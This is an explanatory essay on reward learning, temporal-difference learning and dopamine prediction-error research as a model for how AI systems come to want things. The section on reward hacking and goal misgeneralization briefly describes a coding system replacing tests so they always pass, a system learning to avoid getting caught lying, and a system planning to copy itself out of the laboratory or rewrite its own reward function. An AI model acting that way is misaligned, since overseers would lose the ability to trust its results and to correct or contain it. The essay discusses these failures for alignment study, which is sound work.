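# Brain reward learning as a model for how AI systems acquire values

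## Reward, value and why brains are used to predict what AI systems will want

Several theories in AI alignment take the human brain as a model for how AI systems will come to want things. *AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, defines alignment as the problem of getting AI systems to behave in ways that humans prefer. The theories claim that a baby starts life with circuits that treat some things as good, such as food when she is hungry, and others as bad, such as pain, and that she learns most of what she later wants from the signals these circuits send. Engineers train many AI systems with a similar kind of signal, so if the theories are right about people, the way a child comes to want things may show how an AI system will.

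The vocabulary for this topic comes from reinforcement learning, a term psychologists used before computer scientists adopted it. Sutton and Barto (2018) describe it in the standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*, as learning which action to take in which situation to get as much of a numerical reward as possible. Nobody shows the learner the right action, so it has to try things and see what follows.

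### The parts of a system that learns from reward

In 2022, the researchers Quintin Pope and Alex Turner used the example of a toddler who discovers juice pouches. She first tastes juice more or less by accident, when somebody puts the straw in her mouth and sugar reaches her tongue. Some circuit in her brain responds with a reward. In this technical sense, a reward is the number or signal that a learning system receives at a given moment and that its learning rule treats as good or bad. It isn't the juice itself, and it need not be the same as pleasure.

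The reward function is the rule that determines how much reward arrives and when. The genome fixes a child's reward function, according to the theories discussed here, while programmers write an AI system's. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, shows how a tiny change to the reward code can change what a program learns. AlphaZero, a program that learns board games by playing them, gets better and better at winning if it receives +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. If the two signs are swapped, it gets better and better at losing, which in the board game Reversi amounts to mastering a different game.

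A learner's policy is its rule for choosing actions. Barto, in a handbook chapter also titled *Reinforcement Learning*, writes it as a function π(s, a), the probability that the learner takes action a when it is in state s. Learning means adjusting this policy to increase the return, which is the reward that follows added up over time. Most work uses a discounted return:

$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots$$

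Here r is the reward at each step, and the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later reward count for less. The value function estimates this sum. *Taxonomy and Trends in Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Control Systems* (2025) defines the value function as the return the learner can expect from a state if it follows a given policy from then on.

Suppose, for illustration, that one swallow of juice gives a reward of 1, that every step succeeds, and that γ is 0.9. With the straw at her lips, the child is one step from the reward, and the value of her situation is 1. With the pouch still across the table, she is two steps away, and the value is 0.9. At the kitchen door, she is three steps away, and the value is 0.81. The door has value only because it leads to the juice, and the child has to learn that.

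Many systems split this work between an actor, which chooses the actions, and a critic, which estimates their value. Suppose the pouch turns out to be empty. The critic expected reward and none came, so there is a negative prediction error, the difference between what occurred and what the critic expected. That error lowers the critic's estimate, and it also makes the actor a little less likely to reach for the next pouch. (The rule that does the adjusting, temporal-difference learning, needs a section to itself.)

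A learner may also have a model of the world. The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) uses "model-based" for methods that explicitly learn a model of the system and use it to decide what to do. Consider a child who has always found the pouches on the table but has just seen her father put them in the fridge. Without a model, she can only repeat what has worked, so she goes to the table. With a model, she goes to the fridge, although opening it has never brought her any reward. She is then acting on a plan that she judged by its estimated value, since no reward had arrived yet.

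### Three meanings of "value"

The value of 0.81 at the kitchen door is a number in an algorithm, but a person's values usually means the things she wants or cares about, such as juice, her friends or getting out of debt. "Learned values" are desires of this kind that a person or an AI system has acquired through learning. In ethics, a value is something good or right, whether or not anybody wants it.

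A chess program can assign a number to every position on the board, but it remains an open question whether the program cares about winning in any sense that would apply off the board. Byrnes makes a related distinction between innate drives and goals in *Two subsystems*, a chapter of his online series on brain-like AI, last revised in January 2026. An innate drive, such as pain being bad, is part of the brain's reward function. A goal such as getting out of debt can't be part of it, because the innate circuits contain no concept of debt. On his account, the goal develops through a long interaction between innate drives and learned concepts.

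Byrnes illustrates the gap between desire and morality with the high-functioning sociopath, who can answer questions about honour and justice correctly but feels no desire to act on the answers. He concludes that innate social instincts underlie the desire to behave ethically, and says he takes no position on whether there are moral facts. That restraint seems right, because a complete theory of how desires form would still not show which desires are good. An argument that starts from an AI system's value function needs to justify two separate inferences, first about what the system wants and then about whether it will behave well.

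### The brain parts

Five parts of the brain do most of the work in these theories.

- Midbrain dopamine neurons release the chemical messenger dopamine into the striatum, the cortex and other regions, and the firing of some of them closely resembles a prediction error.
- The striatum, a structure deep in each half of the brain, receives much of that dopamine and helps to select actions and, on many accounts, to estimate their value.
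- The cortex, the folded outer sheet, learns a model of the world and makes plans with it.
- The hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain, regulates hunger, thirst, body temperature and a number of social and sexual behaviours.
- The brainstem, which joins the brain to the spinal cord, runs reflexes and contains sensory circuits of its own that react to innate cues, such as a looming shape overhead.

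Anatomists count the midbrain as the top of the brainstem, so the dopamine neurons in the midbrain are also in the brainstem. The alignment theories rely on a distinction between the parts of the brain that learn and the parts that the genome has largely fixed, but they differ slightly on which parts are which. *Shard Theory: An Overview* places the hardwired reward circuitry in the subcortex (everything beneath the cortex) and much of the trained system in the cortex. Byrnes places the reward function mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem, and he counts the striatum among the parts that learn, although it is also beneath the cortex.

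### Reward hacking and goal misgeneralization

Alignment researchers worry about reward because of two kinds of failure. The first, reward hacking, is earning high reward in a way the designers did not intend. Van Roy's Stanford lecture notes, *Reward Learning* (2025), introduce it with King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and lost his food and his daughter to the wish. In a more current example, a coding system that is rewarded when its program passes a set of tests can either write a correct program or replace the tests with ones that always pass. Byrnes gives a less obvious example. A programmer who wants an honest system might give negative reward for lying, but the reward function can respond only to detected lies, so in practice it penalizes getting caught.

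Goal misgeneralization is learning a goal that fits the reward in training but differs from it in new situations. In *Reward Function Design*, a companion piece from the same month, Byrnes traces it to the separate roles of the reward function and the critic, or value function. Training makes the value function approximate the reward function, but only in situations like those in training. A clever new plan is by definition unlike them, so the value function may misjudge it. Reward corrects the estimate only after the system has carried out the plan, which is too late if the plan was to copy itself out of the laboratory or rewrite its own reward function.

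Byrnes's best example is that many people refuse even to try a highly addictive drug. The drug would produce a great deal of reward, but they have learned to place a low value on the plan "take the drug", and they choose based on that learned value. Some people with an addiction also take naltrexone or disulfiram, which changes how the drug or alcohol will affect them. In effect, they edit their own reward function to fit their learned values. Most readers will admire this, but Byrnes's point is that it looks different to someone who designed the reward function and was counting on it to control the result.

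A system whose learned values track the reward function very closely will exploit the function's mistakes, but if they track it only loosely, the system may end up wanting something that nobody chose. Byrnes discusses stopping the learning between these extremes, but reports that he has no good solution.

### Why alignment researchers look at people

*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) starts from the fact that humans are the only known case in which learning produced generally intelligent agents that care about each other. Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues argue in it that human cooperation arises partly from the brain's architecture, and one of their proposals is to try to infer the brain's reward functions from data. Byrnes offers an existence proof that some reward functions lead to compassion and norm-following, because the human one does so at least some of the time. Shard theory, as introduced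 on AXRP (2023), a podcast on alignment research, focuses on what AI training has in common with human learning within a lifetime. It therefore compares AI training to a child growing up, whereas other alignment writers have compared it to the evolution of the species over millions of years.

An existence proof, though, shows only that an outcome is possible, not how often it happens or what caused it. Mineault and colleagues concede that humans wage war, favour their own groups and fall for manipulation, so they want to copy only selected properties of the brain. The sociopaths also complicate the argument, since they have general intelligence and plenty of social experience but still don't end up caring much about others. Byrnes takes them as evidence that the innate part matters, which is plausible, although he relies partly on personal acquaintance.

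Voudouris and colleagues point out that social norms and institutions do not yet constrain AI systems as they constrain people. If some of human decency depends on neighbours, courts and each person's limited power, then a machine with a perfect copy of our reward function could still turn out worse than we do.

### The inference in five links

Put together, the argument from brains to AI systems has five steps:

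1. The brain learns by prediction error.
2. Dopamine carries that error.
3. Innate circuits set the reward.
4. Learned values grow out of this reward.
5. AI systems trained by reward will acquire their goals in a similar way.

When a reader asked Byrnes whether the brain does reinforcement learning at all, he called the idea "definitely controversial". He thinks much of the disagreement is about definitions. The brain doesn't qualify if the term covers only the algorithms that AI researchers now publish under that name, but it easily qualifies if the term covers anything that obeys Thorndike's law of effect, the old finding that animals repeat actions with satisfying results. The broad definition supports fewer conclusions, because theorems and failure modes of particular algorithms don't automatically apply to everything that learns from consequences.

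Even if the claim about dopamine is false, the brain could still learn by prediction error using some other signal. Innate circuits might supply only part of the reward, if learning also changes what the brain treats as rewarding. On how values grow out of reward, *Shard theory: is it true for humans?* objects that shard theory fits simple conditioning well but leaves out top-down influences on learning. A child may come to value honesty partly because she understood an explanation, and it's not obvious that a history of small rewards accounts for this.

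Neuroscience alone doesn't establish how AI systems will acquire values. An otherwise favourable essay on Byrnes's work in the magazine Asterisk accepts that his model of the brain has little relevance to AI safety if large language models turn out to be sufficient for general intelligence. Such models acquire most of their knowledge by predicting text and are trained with reward afterwards. Byrnes expects the field to return to systems that learn mainly from reward, and says Yann LeCun, Richard Sutton and David Silver are among those who agree. One of his reasons is that a person learns to drive in about a week with little instruction, whereas self-driving cars took dozens of experts, fifteen years and some five billion dollars. A reader replied that the person already has evolved eyesight and years of everyday experience, and drives on roads designed for humans, which weakens Byrnes's comparison.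 Another reader argued that reward already plays a growing role in training language models, often with a second model assigning it based on a written specification. If so, the resemblance between these models and brains is a matter of degree, and evidence about brains might be somewhat relevant to them.

Even if the fifth link in the chain holds, it shows only that AI systems acquire values through a process like the brain's. A system that learned this way but had a different reward function would presumably acquire different values from ours, which is why people who accept most of the chain can still disagree about how worried to be.

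Two of the main theories build on reward learning. In his account of brain-like AGI (artificial general intelligence that uses learning and planning algorithms similar to the brain's), Byrnes says that innate circuits, which he calls the "Steering Subsystem", direct a large learning system. He says such an AI would likewise get its motives from whatever reward function its programmers wrote. Shard theory, which Pope and Turner proposed and CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* summarises, holds that human values are "shards", influences on decisions that past rewards left behind and that become active in particular contexts. Active inference, a rival to both theories, describes an agent that acts to make its observations match those it expects or prefers, with no separate reward signal. If that is the right description of the brain, the argument from brain reward to AI values, as given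 here, fails at its first step, and predicting what an AI system will want would require asking what it expects to observe.

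## How temporal-difference learning turns rewards into learned values

Temporal-difference (TD) learning extends a rule for how animals learn to predict, which the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published in 1972. They mainly wanted to explain blocking, an effect Leon Kamin had found in conditioning experiments. In these experiments, an animal learns that a neutral signal, such as a tone, comes before something that matters to it, such as food or a puff of air in the eye. Blocking is evidence against the view, held by many psychologists before then, that the animal learns this just by meeting the two close together in time, often enough.

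Sutton and Barto describe a version with rabbits. The experimenter sounds a tone before each puff of air until the rabbit closes its inner eyelid at the tone. She then presents a light with the tone before the same puffs. When she later shows the light alone, the rabbit hardly responds. Rabbits that skipped the tone-only stage learn about the light normally, even though they have seen it paired with the puff no more often than the first rabbit.

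In simplified form, the Rescorla-Wagner rule for the light is:

$$\Delta V_{\text{light}} = \alpha\,(R - V_{\text{total}})$$

Here V_light is the strength with which the light predicts the puff, and ΔV_light is the change in it after one trial. R is the size of the puff, V_total is the summed strength of all the signals present, and α is a step size between 0 and 1. The bracketed term is the prediction error. Suppose R is 1 and the tone alone has already reached a strength of 1. The error is then 0, so the light's strength stays at 0 however often it appears with the tone, and the rabbit doesn't have to notice that the light is redundant. In an untrained rabbit, with α at 0.2, the tone and light both rise to 0.2 after one joint trial and 0.32 after two, and they end up at 0.5 each.

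The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that the rule captures many but not all aspects of conditioning. It treats a trial as a single event, so it cannot represent the order or timing of signals within the trial. It also cannot account for second-order conditioning. Pavlov described a dog that had learned to salivate at a metronome because food followed it. His assistant then showed the dog a black square before the metronome, without any food. After ten such trials, the dog salivated at the square, even though food had never followed it.

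### Learning from the next prediction

Sutton and Barto added a way for one prediction to correct another. *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences* (Sutton, 1988) describes a forecaster who predicts every day whether it will rain on Saturday. On Monday he puts the chance at 50%, and on Tuesday at 75%. With a conventional method he has to wait until Saturday to find out how wrong Monday's forecast was, but with a TD method he can raise his forecast for days like Monday as soon as he makes Tuesday's forecast.

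Learning from a later prediction can work better than learning from the actual outcome. Sutton illustrates this with a board game. A player knows from long experience that a certain position loses 90% of the time. She reaches it from a position she has never seen before, and happens to win. If she learns only from the outcome, she will conclude that the new position is a winning one, whereas learning from the next prediction would lead her to conclude that it is probably bad, which makes better use of what she knows. The method depends on the later estimate being roughly right, and early in learning it often isn't.

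For a learner that receives rewards, the TD error is:

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(\text{next}) - V(\text{now})$$

- δ (delta) is the prediction error.
- r is the reward that arrives on the step from the current state to the next one.
- V(now) is the value estimate for the state the learner is leaving, and V(next) is the estimate for the state it enters.
- γ (gamma) is the discount factor.

The learner then corrects the earlier estimate:

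$$V(\text{now}) \leftarrow V(\text{now}) + \alpha\,\delta$$

The step size α sets how much of the error the learner corrects at once. Lecture slides from Princeton University (2022) show this update next to the Rescorla-Wagner one, and the main difference is the target. The Rescorla-Wagner target is the outcome of the current trial, while the TD target is the reward on the current step plus the value of the state the learner has reached.

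That extra term explains the result with Pavlov's dog. The metronome already has a high value when it follows the square, so the error is positive and the square gains value without any food. The gain is temporary because the metronome loses value when food no longer follows it. Both simulations of the TD model and experiments with animals show this rise and fall.

TD learning also led to an untested prediction about blocking. If the added signal starts earlier than the trained one, it should escape blocking, and the trained signal should gradually lose strength to it. Kehoe, Schreurs and Graham confirmed this in rabbits in 1987. A confirmed prediction is better evidence than a fit to known results, although learning to blink before an air puff is very different from forming human ambitions.

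### A worked example

Suppose a child hears the fridge door open (the cue), waits a moment (the delay) and then gets a swallow of juice worth a reward of 1. Let α be 0.5 and γ be 1, and let all values start at 0. The trial ends with the juice, so the state after it has a value of 0.

On the first trial, no values change until the juice comes. The error at that point is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, and adding half of it to V(delay) raises V(delay) to 0.5. V(cue) stays at 0 because V(delay) was still 0 when the child moved from the cue to the delay.

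On the second trial, the step from cue to delay gives an error of 0 + 0.5 − 0 = 0.5, so V(cue) becomes 0.25. The juice now gives an error of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so V(delay) rises to 0.75. On the third trial, the errors are 0.5 for the step from cue to delay and 0.25 for the juice, so V(cue) becomes 0.5 and V(delay) becomes 0.875.

There is also an error when the fridge first opens. The child can't predict when that will happen, and most moments of her afternoon don't lead to juice, so the value of those moments stays close to 0. The error when the cue arrives is therefore the current V(cue).

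| Trial | Error when the cue arrives | Error from cue to delay | Error at the juice | V(cue) afterwards | V(delay) afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.6875 | 0.9375 |
| After long training | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The three errors in each row add up to 1, which is the reward the child did not expect at the start of the trial. Learning moves this surprise from the juice to the earliest sign of juice, without removing it. If the fridge always opened just after a particular song, the error would move to the song. Neuroscientists later recorded a similar shift in dopamine neurons.

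Now suppose that, after long training, the carton is empty. When no juice comes, the error is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1, and V(delay) drops to 0.5. V(cue) stays at 1 because the child had already left that state when the error occurred. The cue loses value only on the next trial, when the step to the delay gives an error of 0.5 − 1 = −0.5.

### Training an actor with the same error

So far the child has only learned to predict. In an actor-critic system, the error that corrects the critic also trains the actor. Suppose the playroom has a value of 0.3 and the kitchen a value of 0.8. When the child walks from the playroom to the kitchen, she hasn't had any juice yet, so the reward is 0 and the error is 0 + 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. The critic raises its estimate for the playroom, and the actor becomes more likely to choose walking to the kitchen next time.

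The actor also has to credit the action taken. In a simple version that Sutton and Barto describe, the actor has two options, here walking and staying. It adjusts its preference for walking in proportion to δ(A − p), where δ is the error, A is 1 for walking and 0 for staying, and p was the probability of walking. If p was 0.2, walking multiplies the error by 0.8, but if p was 0.9, it multiplies the error by only 0.1. So an unusual action that turns out well changes the actor more than a routine one does.

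Training pushes the critic's errors towards zero and makes the actor more likely to choose actions that produce positive errors. In this design the actor learns from the error rather than directly from the reward. The error depends partly on the critic's estimates, so mistaken estimates can train the wrong behaviour until experience corrects them.

Psychologists call the effect of the kitchen on the child conditioned reinforcement. Sutton and Barto give the example of money, which people work for because of what it predicts. Conditioned reinforcement is the simplest account of how someone could come to want something that the genome doesn't specify. But a value learned this way should fade when the reward stops, as it does with Pavlov's square. A woman who keeps her promises for decades to her own disadvantage fits the account only if honesty keeps bringing her some reward, perhaps a social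 one, or if something protects the learned value from correction.

### Eligibility traces

With the plain TD rule, value moves back one state per trial. If ten steps separated the fridge from the juice, the first step would gain no value until the tenth trial. An eligibility trace speeds this up by temporarily marking each state the learner has just visited. The trace rises by 1 at each visit and is then multiplied by γλ at every step, where λ (lambda) is a number between 0 and 1. The learner updates all the marked states at once, changing the value of each by α times δ times its trace.

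In the juice example with λ at 0.8, the delay has a trace of 1 and the cue a trace of 0.8 when the juice arrives on the first trial. V(delay) becomes 0.5 as before, but V(cue) is already 0.4. Setting λ to 0 gives the plain rule. With λ at 1, earlier states get full credit, and Sutton proved that for simple linear predictors the total change over a sequence is the same as if the learner had waited for the outcome before updating.

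The physiologist Harry Klopf proposed in 1972 that the connections between neurons keep traces like these. Sutton and Barto cite experiments in which lasting changes in the connections from the cortex to the striatum occurred only if a dopamine pulse arrived within seconds of the right pattern of activity. They call this evidence indirect, and the molecular mechanism was still unknown when they wrote.

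### What counts as a state

The equations don't specify what counts as a state. Suppose the child can't tell the fridge door from the cupboard door by sound, the two open equally often, and only the fridge leads to juice. She treats both sounds as one state, whose value settles around 0.5. She is then pleasantly surprised whenever juice comes and disappointed whenever it doesn't, and more practice won't change this. If she learns to hear the difference, the values separate to 1 and 0 under the same rule and the same rewards.

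The learned prediction also depends on how the model represents time. Ludvig, Sutton and Kehoe (2012) simulated a signal that came 25 time steps before the event it predicted. When they gave each moment of the signal its own state, the prediction climbed steadily and peaked when the event was due. When a single feature stood for the whole signal, the prediction stayed almost flat. A set of overlapping, gradually fading features produced a curve close to the first one after 200 trials. Researchers can pick whichever representation fits their data, and critics complain that this makes the theory hard to refute.

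The choice also matters for alignment, since reward can attach value only to features that the learner represents. Blocking can keep even a represented feature from gaining value. Suppose an AI system already predicts its reward perfectly from a rater's approval. If being truthful always comes with approval in later training, the prediction error stays at zero, and a rule driven by that error gives truthfulness no value of its own. Real training is noisier, but the example suggests that the order in which a system encounters features could affect what it ends up valuing.

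### Planning by an estimate

A model-based planner uses the value function to judge futures it hasn't reached. Sutton and Barto's example is a program that plays noughts and crosses. It gives every unfinished position a starting value of 0.5, its initial guess at the chance of winning. Before each move it looks at the positions it could create and usually picks the one with the highest value. A planner that looks k steps ahead can score a plan like this:

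$$\text{score} = \hat r_1 + \gamma \hat r_2 + \dots + \gamma^{k-1}\hat r_k + \gamma^k V(\text{state after } k \text{ steps})$$

The hats mark rewards that the model predicts. V estimates the rewards beyond the planning horizon, so the whole score is a prediction.

Rats seem to make forecasts of this kind. Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained rats to press a lever for sugar pellets. They then took the lever away, gave some of the rats free pellets and made them sick with lithium chloride. When they returned the lever, which no longer delivered pellets, those rats pressed it less from the start, although pressing had never led to sickness. The usual explanation, which some psychologists dispute, is that the rats combined "the lever gives pellets" with "pellets are bad". In a follow-up by Adams, rats trained with 100 rewarded presses also pressed less, but rats trained with 500 kept pressing out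 of habit.

In both groups, the rats' behaviour depended on what they had learned before the test. The alignment arguments rely on this property of reward learning. The agent plans using its learned estimates, and reward can correct them only afterwards. Sutton and Barto say more generally that a learner seeks states with the highest value, not the highest reward.

This gap can last indefinitely. Suppose a child correctly expects a reward of 0.5 from one cup, but expects 0.3 from another that would give her 1. If she always takes the cup she expects more from, she never tries the better one. Her prediction errors are zero, and she gets half the reward she could have. If she had overestimated the second cup instead, she would have tried it and corrected her estimate. Designers make learning programs occasionally try moves that seem worse, partly to correct such underestimates, but a capable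 planner might avoid these experiments if it expected them to go badly.

This property doesn't hold for every method. Some methods, such as genetic algorithms, never estimate values, and a programmer can give a planner the reward function itself, so that it can calculate the reward for an imagined outcome in advance. This works well in board games because the program can recognise a win, but in most other settings the planner still has to predict the outcome, and its prediction can be wrong. Knowing the reward function isn't enough to predict the choices of a system that has only learned estimates. One also has to know which features those estimates depend on, since the wrong ones can lead to goal misgeneralization.

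## How dopamine came to be read as a prediction error

Psychologists and computer scientists developed temporal-difference learning without knowing whether any neuron carried its error signal. Neuroscientists had separately linked dopamine to reward. *The learning primacy hypothesis of dopamine*, a 2025 review, traces that work back to 1954, when James Olds and Peter Milner found several regions of the rat brain where electrical stimulation reinforced behaviour. Later researchers found that blocking dopamine disrupted this effect and that addictive drugs trigger dopamine release. But an electrode excites many kinds of cell at once and a drug acts for a long time, so neither method could show what dopamine neurons do from moment to moment.

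From the 1980s, the neurophysiologist Wolfram Schultz recorded the firing of dopamine neurons in awake monkeys. The firing was clearly related to reward, but, as *Dopamine and temporal difference learning* (Dabney and Kurth-Nelson, DeepMind, 2020) describes, it also depended on what the animal sensed and changed as the animal gained experience. This was puzzling because a neuron that simply registered a juice reward would do neither.

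In 1996, Read Montague, Peter Dayan and Terrence Sejnowski published a theory that could explain this. They started from Hebbian learning, the idea that a connection between two neurons grows stronger when both are active together. In their version, the change also depends on a prediction error, which dopamine neurons send to large parts of the brain. A year later, Montague and Dayan published a paper with Schultz in *Science* that compared his recordings with the TD algorithm.

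### Three patterns in the recordings

The recordings match the prediction errors in the earlier example of the child, the fridge and the juice.

Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, describe the corresponding patterns in the monkeys:

- When a reward came unexpectedly, the neurons fired a burst.
- Once a cue reliably predicted the reward, they fired a burst at the cue, and the reward itself no longer changed their firing.
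- When the cue came but the reward didn't, their firing dipped below its usual rate.

Neuroscientists call these brief changes phasic dopamine activity. According to the review *Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity*, a typical burst lasts one or two hundred milliseconds.

The second pattern counts against the simplest alternative, that the neurons respond to juice itself, because the same juice stops affecting them once the monkey can predict it. The dip is even harder to explain without a prediction, because nothing happens in the room at that moment. The neurons must be responding to the difference between what came and what the brain had predicted.

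The anatomy also suited the theory. An actor-critic system needs to send the same error to both the actor and the critic. Dopamine neurons are few, but they connect to many brain areas, which is roughly what one would expect of a signal that has to reach many places at once.

The theory also gave researchers a new way to think about addiction. With juice, the error shrinks to zero as the prediction improves. If a drug causes a burst of dopamine however well the person predicts it, the error never reaches zero, and the learned value of anything that comes before the drug keeps rising. Dudhabhate and Costa note that researchers still dispute this explanation, but think that only a precise theory of dopamine could have made such an idea testable.

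Other laboratories have since found the same basic patterns in other tasks and species, and with other ways of measuring dopamine. Dudhabhate and Costa call the resemblance to a prediction error probably one of the most replicated findings in neuroscience. However, only 55 to 80% of the dopamine neurons in the 1997 paper showed it, and later work found it most clearly in neurons that run from the ventral tegmental area, in the midbrain, to the lower part of the striatum. There are also rival accounts of what the signal means. In one model, ANCCR, dopamine signals that an event is worth tracing back to its causes.

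### Testing whether the signal causes learning

Recordings can show that dopamine activity closely tracks prediction errors, but not that it causes learning. Testing that requires changing dopamine activity directly and seeing whether learning changes.

In 2001, Pascale Waelti, Anthony Dickinson and Schultz ran a blocking experiment in monkeys, similar to the one with rabbits. As Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues (2013) summarise it in *A Causal Link Between Prediction Errors, Dopamine Neurons and Learning*, the dopamine neurons responded little or not at all to the predicted reward, and the animals failed to learn about the redundant cue. Since this cue and the reward did occur together, the experiment separates a prediction error from mere pairing, but it still shows only a correlation between dopamine activity and learning.

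Steinberg and colleagues then produced the missing burst using optogenetics, a technique that makes chosen neurons fire in response to light. Their rats were genetically modified so that a virus could add a light-sensitive protein to dopamine neurons only, and an optical fibre carried laser light to the ventral tegmental area.

The rats first learned, over 14 or 15 sessions, that a sound meant sugar water. For the next four days, a flashing lamp accompanied the sound, and the rats got the same sugar water. Normally the sound would block learning about the lamp. In one group, the experimenters switched on the laser for a second each time the sugar water came, so that the dopamine neurons fired when they would otherwise have stayed quiet. A second group got the same laser pulses between trials. A third group got the pulses with the sugar water but lacked the genetic modification, so the laser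 couldn't activate their dopamine neurons.

A day later, the experimenters flashed the lamp alone, with no sugar water and no laser. The first group spent more time at the drinking port during the flashes than either of the other groups. The difference was clear on the first of three test trials, but averaged over all three it just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.055). The experiment used only 28 rats, so the result isn't overwhelming by itself. The second group is an important comparison because those rats received as much stimulation, but at the wrong time, and it didn't increase their response to the lamp.

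The same team also tested the negative error. They taught rats to expect sugar water after a sound, then replaced it with plain water in one experiment and with nothing in another. Rats normally then lose interest in the sound. Three seconds of stimulation at the moment when the sugar water was due made them keep going to the port for longer, and part of the effect remained the next day without the laser. In TD terms, the added burst cancels some of the negative error that would otherwise lower the value of the sound, but not all of it, because the rats still responded less than before.

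One objection is that the laser simply made the sugar water better. The TD formula can't distinguish this from a direct increase in the error, because the reward is one of the terms in the error, and adding 0.5 to either changes the learned value by the same amount. Steinberg and colleagues therefore tested whether stimulation made the rats like a drink more. They offered two flavours that the rats liked equally, grape and tropical punch, and stimulated the dopamine neurons while the rats drank one of them. Afterwards the rats still showed no preference for that flavour.

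Piquet, Tensaouti and Parkes (2025) address the same question in *Dopamine and learning*, a commentary in *Current Biology* on a newer study. They conclude that dopamine drives learning by producing a prediction error, and that a change in how much the animal values the reward is not enough to explain the learning. This agrees with the flavour test, which would be weak evidence on its own for such an important distinction because it depends on finding no difference.

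*Recent advances* describes similar evidence from a monkey experiment in which juice followed one picture, and juice plus optogenetic stimulation followed another. The monkey's dopamine neurons came to respond more strongly to the second picture, and over 20 to 25 repetitions the monkey came to prefer it. Inhibiting dopamine neurons has roughly the opposite effect, making animals avoid the place where it happens.

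So a well-timed dopamine burst can cause learning, but it is less certain that it does so by giving the cue value, as the TD account requires. In *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning*, rats learned what followed a cue without the cue gaining value.

The human evidence is weaker. In 2006, Mathias Pessiglione and colleagues gave some volunteers L-dopa, which the body turns into dopamine, others haloperidol, which blocks some dopamine receptors, and the rest a placebo. The volunteers had to learn which of two symbols was more likely to win them money and, in separate trials, which was more likely to avoid a loss. *Reinforcement Learning and Dopamine in Schizophrenia* reports that L-dopa strengthened learning from wins and the prediction-error signal in brain scans of the striatum, while haloperidol weakened both. Neither drug had these effects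 in the loss trials.

Each group had only 13 people, however, and *L-DOPA and oxytocin influence the neural correlates of performance monitoring* notes that the brain signal was larger under L-dopa than under haloperidol, but not than under placebo. *Dopamine regulates decision thresholds in human reinforcement learning in males* used the same task and found no credible evidence that L-dopa improved learning or that the drugs changed the striatal signal. Its doses were higher, though, and at the higher dose haloperidol may actually have raised dopamine in the striatum. Drug studies are also an imprecise test of the theory, because a pill changes dopamine for much longer than the brief bursts the theory is about. The causal case therefore rests mostly on experiments in rats, with some support from monkeys.

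### An idea from game-playing programs

Two decades after the *Science* paper, neuroscientists took another idea about dopamine from AI research. Standard TD learning predicts the average reward. Suppose one cup always gives a child a reward of 0.5, while another gives her 1 or 0 with equal chance. Both cups end up with a value of 0.5, although only the second cup's reward is uncertain.

Distributional reinforcement learning keeps track of the spread of possible rewards as well as the average. Computer scientists developed it for artificial agents, and it considerably improved the scores of programs that play Atari video games. Dabney and Kurth-Nelson say researchers are still working out why it helps so much, but they think a key part of the answer is that predicting the whole range of rewards gives a neural network a richer signal to learn from.

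The simplest version makes one change to TD learning. The system has many value estimates, and each has two step sizes, α⁺ for positive errors and α⁻ for negative ones. An estimate stops moving, on average, when the upward and downward corrections balance:

$$\alpha^{+}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(R-V,\,0)\big] = \alpha^{-}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(V-R,\,0)\big]$$

Here R is the reward received, V is the estimate, and 𝔼 is the average over many trials. The left side is the average upward correction, and the right side is the average downward correction.

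For the cup that gives 1 or 0, if α⁺ is 0.3 and α⁻ is 0.1, the estimate settles at about 0.75. A good outcome then raises it by 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.075, and a bad outcome lowers it by 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.075. With the step sizes swapped, it settles at about 0.25, and with equal step sizes it settles at the average, 0.5. For the cup that always gives 0.5, all three estimates settle at 0.5. A set of optimistic and pessimistic estimates therefore distinguishes the two cups, which a single average can't do.

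Statisticians call this balance point an expectile. *Disappointment Aversion and Expectiles* (Bellini, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2026) connects expectiles to an economic theory of people who give more weight to disappointments than to pleasant surprises. On this account, someone could acquire this attitude just by learning faster from bad surprises than from good ones.

If dopamine neurons carry the errors for a set of estimates like this, they should respond differently from one another to the same reward. A medium-sized drink exceeds a low estimate but falls short of a high one. Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues looked for these differences in recordings from mice (*A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning*, 2020). The mice received one of seven amounts of liquid at random, from 0.1 to 20 microlitres. For each neuron, the researchers estimated the reversal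 point, the amount at which its response changed from a dip to a burst. In the standard theory, all the neurons should have the same reversal point.

Dabney and colleagues found large differences between neurons. When a mouse got 5 microlitres, 13 of the 40 neurons fired significantly above their usual rate and 10 significantly below it. To check that this wasn't noise, they split the trials in half at random, and the reversal points from one half predicted those from the other (R = 0.58). They also found both kinds in a single mouse, where 6 of 16 neurons fired above their usual rate and 5 below it.

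The theory also predicts that a neuron with a high reversal point should respond more steeply to positive errors than to negative ones, because that imbalance makes an estimate optimistic. Dabney and colleagues found this correlation. It is probably their most convincing result, because noise or a fixed bias in each neuron could produce different reversal points but wouldn't explain why they correlate with the imbalance.

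In a second task, three smells signalled a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of a drink to the mice. Some neurons responded to the 50% smell almost as they did to the 90% one, and others almost as they did to the 10% one. Of 31 neurons, 10 were significantly optimistic and 9 significantly pessimistic, when chance alone would produce about 3 in total. Nearby inhibitory neurons showed a similar mix. Earlier work suggests that these neurons supply the prediction used to compute the error.

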